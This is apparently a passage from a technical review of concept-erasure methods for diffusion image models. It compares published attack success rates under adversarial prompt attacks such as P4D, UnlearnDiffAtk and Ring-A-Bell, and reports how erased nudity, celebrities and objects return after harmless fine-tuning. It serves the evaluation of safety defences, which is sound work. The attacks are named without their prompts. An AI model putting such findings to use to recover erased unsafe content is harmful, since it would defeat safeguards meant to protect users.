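The percentages suggest that *AEGIS* used about 142 prompts per test, *EGLOCE* used 142 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 79 for Ring-A-Bell, and *ActErase* used about 90 to 100 for each test shown. The *EGLOCE* table doesn't give SLD's strength setting, which matters as much for hostile prompts as for ordinary ones.

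UCE and SLD failed on more than nine in ten P4D prompts. The UnlearnDiffAtk results are harder to interpret because ESD scores between 73% and 80% in *AEGIS* and in the paper by Yin and colleagues, but below 30% in the other two, probably because the papers ran two different tests under that name. In *AEGIS*, the hostile prompts are fitted to the altered model. The UnlearnDiffAtk project also supplies the 142 ordinary prompts that Yin and colleagues used, and a paper that ran only those would get a much lower rate. ESD's 29.6% and 27.2% are much closer to its results on ordinary prompts (14% and 20%) than to its results on hostile ones. If so, SLD's 57% is also a rate on ordinary prompts, and its rate on fitted prompts could be higher.

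*ActErase* reports the same eight body-part counts for UCE on ordinary I2P prompts as MACE's comparison, although *ActErase* used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MACE's comparison used version 1.4. The *ActErase* results for UCE on ordinary and hostile prompts may therefore come from two different edited models.

### Why SalUn's rates are so low

SalUn has by far the lowest rates in the table, but its FID in *AEGIS* is 33.62, compared with 16.7 for the base model. This is the damaged nudity model that often fails to draw even a single ordinary object. A model that can't produce coherent pictures will resist any hostile prompt. Yin and colleagues showed this with two deliberately weakened versions of their method, S-GRACE. Both had a 0% attack success rate on UnlearnDiffAtk, but their CLIP scores fell from about 31 to below 17.

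Objects are a better test of SalUn because the images stay close to normal. *AEGIS* used 50 prompts per class and a ResNet-50 classifier to detect the objects.

| Object erased with SalUn | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID (base model 16.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 64% | 42% | 18.03 |
| Parachute | 86% | 74% | 18.87 |
| Tench | 32% | 14% | 17.97 |

In SalUn's original test with ordinary prompts, the classifier recognised an erased object in at most 1.2% of images. However, hostile prompts can often bring the object back where SalUn leaves the rest of the model working. *AEGIS* gives SalUn rates of 12% for garbage trucks and 28% for tench in its discussion, but these don't match the SalUn entries in its table.

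### Newer defences

Methods designed to withstand hostile prompts do better without ruining the images. AEGIS has attack success rates of 12.1% under P4D and 8.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk, with an FID of 17.43. S-GRACE has rates of 14.8% and 12.7%, and its FID is about one point above the base model's.

Attack success rates depend on which part of the model the method edits. For AdvUnlearn, an earlier defence, Yin and colleagues report 21.1% on UnlearnDiffAtk, while *AEGIS* reports 64.8%. The gap is probably because *AEGIS* applied every method to the U-Net, whereas AdvUnlearn can also edit the text encoder. The lower figure is therefore relevant mainly to hosted services, since users of a public release can restore the original encoder. The same applies to S-GRACE, which edits only the text encoder. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to one other attack.

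Progress on nudity doesn't carry over to other harms. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, with Q16 as the detector, S-GRACE still failed on 38% of 101 violence prompts and 73% of 98 prompts about illegal activity, while ESD failed on 79% and 85%.

### Rates on Flux

*EraseAnything++* reports four hostile tests on Flux.1 [dev], none of which includes SLD, SalUn or the unaltered model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 109 prompts.

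| Test | EraseAnything | EraseAnything++ | UCE | MACE | ESD-u | ESD-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 71.55% | 68.80% | 77.98% | 79.81% | 70.64% | 76.14% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 29.36% | 22.93% | 22.93% | 32.11% | 18.34% | 11.01% |
| Ring-A-Bell Union | 32.11% | 30.27% | 29.36% | 40.36% | 29.36% | 24.77% |
| ReFlux | 88.99% | 86.24% | – | 85.32% | 89.91% | 86.24% |

In the paper's table, EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rate only on UnlearnDiffAtk, although the paper claims the lowest rate on every benchmark. Its lead over ESD-u there is two prompts out of 109, which could be chance. Both versions of ESD do better than EraseAnything++ on Ring-A-Bell, ESD and UCE do better on the Union version, and MACE does better on ReFlux. The gap between EraseAnything and UCE on UnlearnDiffAtk is seven prompts, which could also be chance.

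ESD-x appears to resist Ring-A-Bell best, which is suspicious because it hardly suppressed nudity on ordinary I2P prompts. Perhaps the Ring-A-Bell prompts work badly on Flux. A column for the unaltered model would show whether they do. On ReFlux, every method with a result failed at least 85% of the time, which is the clearest evidence in the table that the models can still generate nudity.

### What returns after harmless fine-tuning

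Erased content can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this "concept resurgence". They tested UCE, SalUn, ESD, MACE, EraseDiff, SDD and ScissorHands on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but did not test SLD or EraseAnything.

After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on harmless images of the same general kind, then repeated the test. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of ten others. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts whose images Q16 had never flagged. They used LoRA for most models and full fine-tuning for the UCE models. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

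| Erased content | UCE | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 0.1% → 0.4% | 36.3% → 93.9% | 14.4% → 95.0% |
| Iron Man | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| Three kinds of object | 2.3% → 3.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| Unsafe content | 64.9% → 67.0% | 84.0% → 87.2% | 54.7% → 84.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that concepts erased by SalUn also largely return in every task, but their figures support this only for celebrities. SalUn had mostly failed to erase objects and unsafe content before the fine-tuning began, so little had been erased that could return.

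UCE's erasure was very stable under further training. This could have been partly because the training missed the layers UCE had edited, so in another test only the cross-attention layers were fine-tuned. Even then, the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4% of images. For unsafe content, however, 65% of the test images were already unsafe before further training, so this stability is of little use.

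The unsafe category covers hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, detected with Q16. It excludes nudity, so the study can't show how well nudity removal survives fine-tuning. The most worrying result was on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where ESD's rate rose from 15.5% to 78.0%. UCE's rose from 65.2% to 71.5%.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also argue from a simplified linear model that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the new training data overlaps with the erased concept. Let $C$ be the set of directions that represent the concept, $P_C$ the projection onto it, and $S$ the set of directions in which the new data pushes the weights. If the edited weights $W$ are zero on $C$, their bound on the training gradient is

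$$\|P_C\nabla_W L_t\|_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)},$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$, measures the overlap. But the smallest eigenvalue is zero as soon as a single direction lies outside $S$ or $C$, and the bound then says nothing. Working out the gradient directly gives $P_C\nabla_W L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$, which doesn't depend on the new images at all. In this model the weights on $C$ start to change because the model needs them to remove noise, whatever the images show. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of resurgence than the theory is.

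The study has since appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, according to the reference list of *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026). *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a broader finding by George and colleagues that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts consistently revived the erased content in every method they examined. If those methods included UCE, its stability in the earlier study may depend on the particular training data or the concepts erased.

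### Hidden or removed?

The celebrity results are the best evidence that these methods can hide a concept without removing it. The altered model draws an erased person's face again after training on pictures of ten other people. Those pictures contain no information about the erased face, so that information must have stayed in the model's weights. The violence results are weaker evidence, because a model might partly relearn a violent scene from harmless pictures of people and objects. UCE's stability under further training doesn't prove that it removes concepts, since its edit doesn't change the layers that draw the picture, and hostile prompts often got past it.

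Suppression can still be useful, because most people who use an image generator aren't attacking it. ESD's reduction from 92% to 14% on ordinary prompts would spare many users an image they didn't ask for. Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves call concept unlearning a valuable tool for developers.

This second reading fits a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights and can add other safeguards. If a checker on the finished images missed one unsafe picture in ten, independently of the erasure, ESD's 14% on ordinary prompts would become 1.4%, and its 80% on UnlearnDiffAtk would become 8%. The real figures would probably be higher, because the pictures that get past an erasure may be harder for a checker to recognise. A hosted service can also use SLD, since its customers can't turn it off. But a company that fine-tunes its own model must repeat the safety tests after every update,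 and one that lets customers fine-tune it takes on much of the risk of a public release.

A publisher that releases a model's weights should assume that erasure has only hidden the concept. Anyone can train the model further, and even someone with an innocent purpose may undo the erasure without noticing. A publisher that relies on erasure should therefore report the attack success rate for the exact weights it releases, and test them again after harmless fine-tuning. None of the four methods is sufficient protection for a public release if even a rare failure would be unacceptable.
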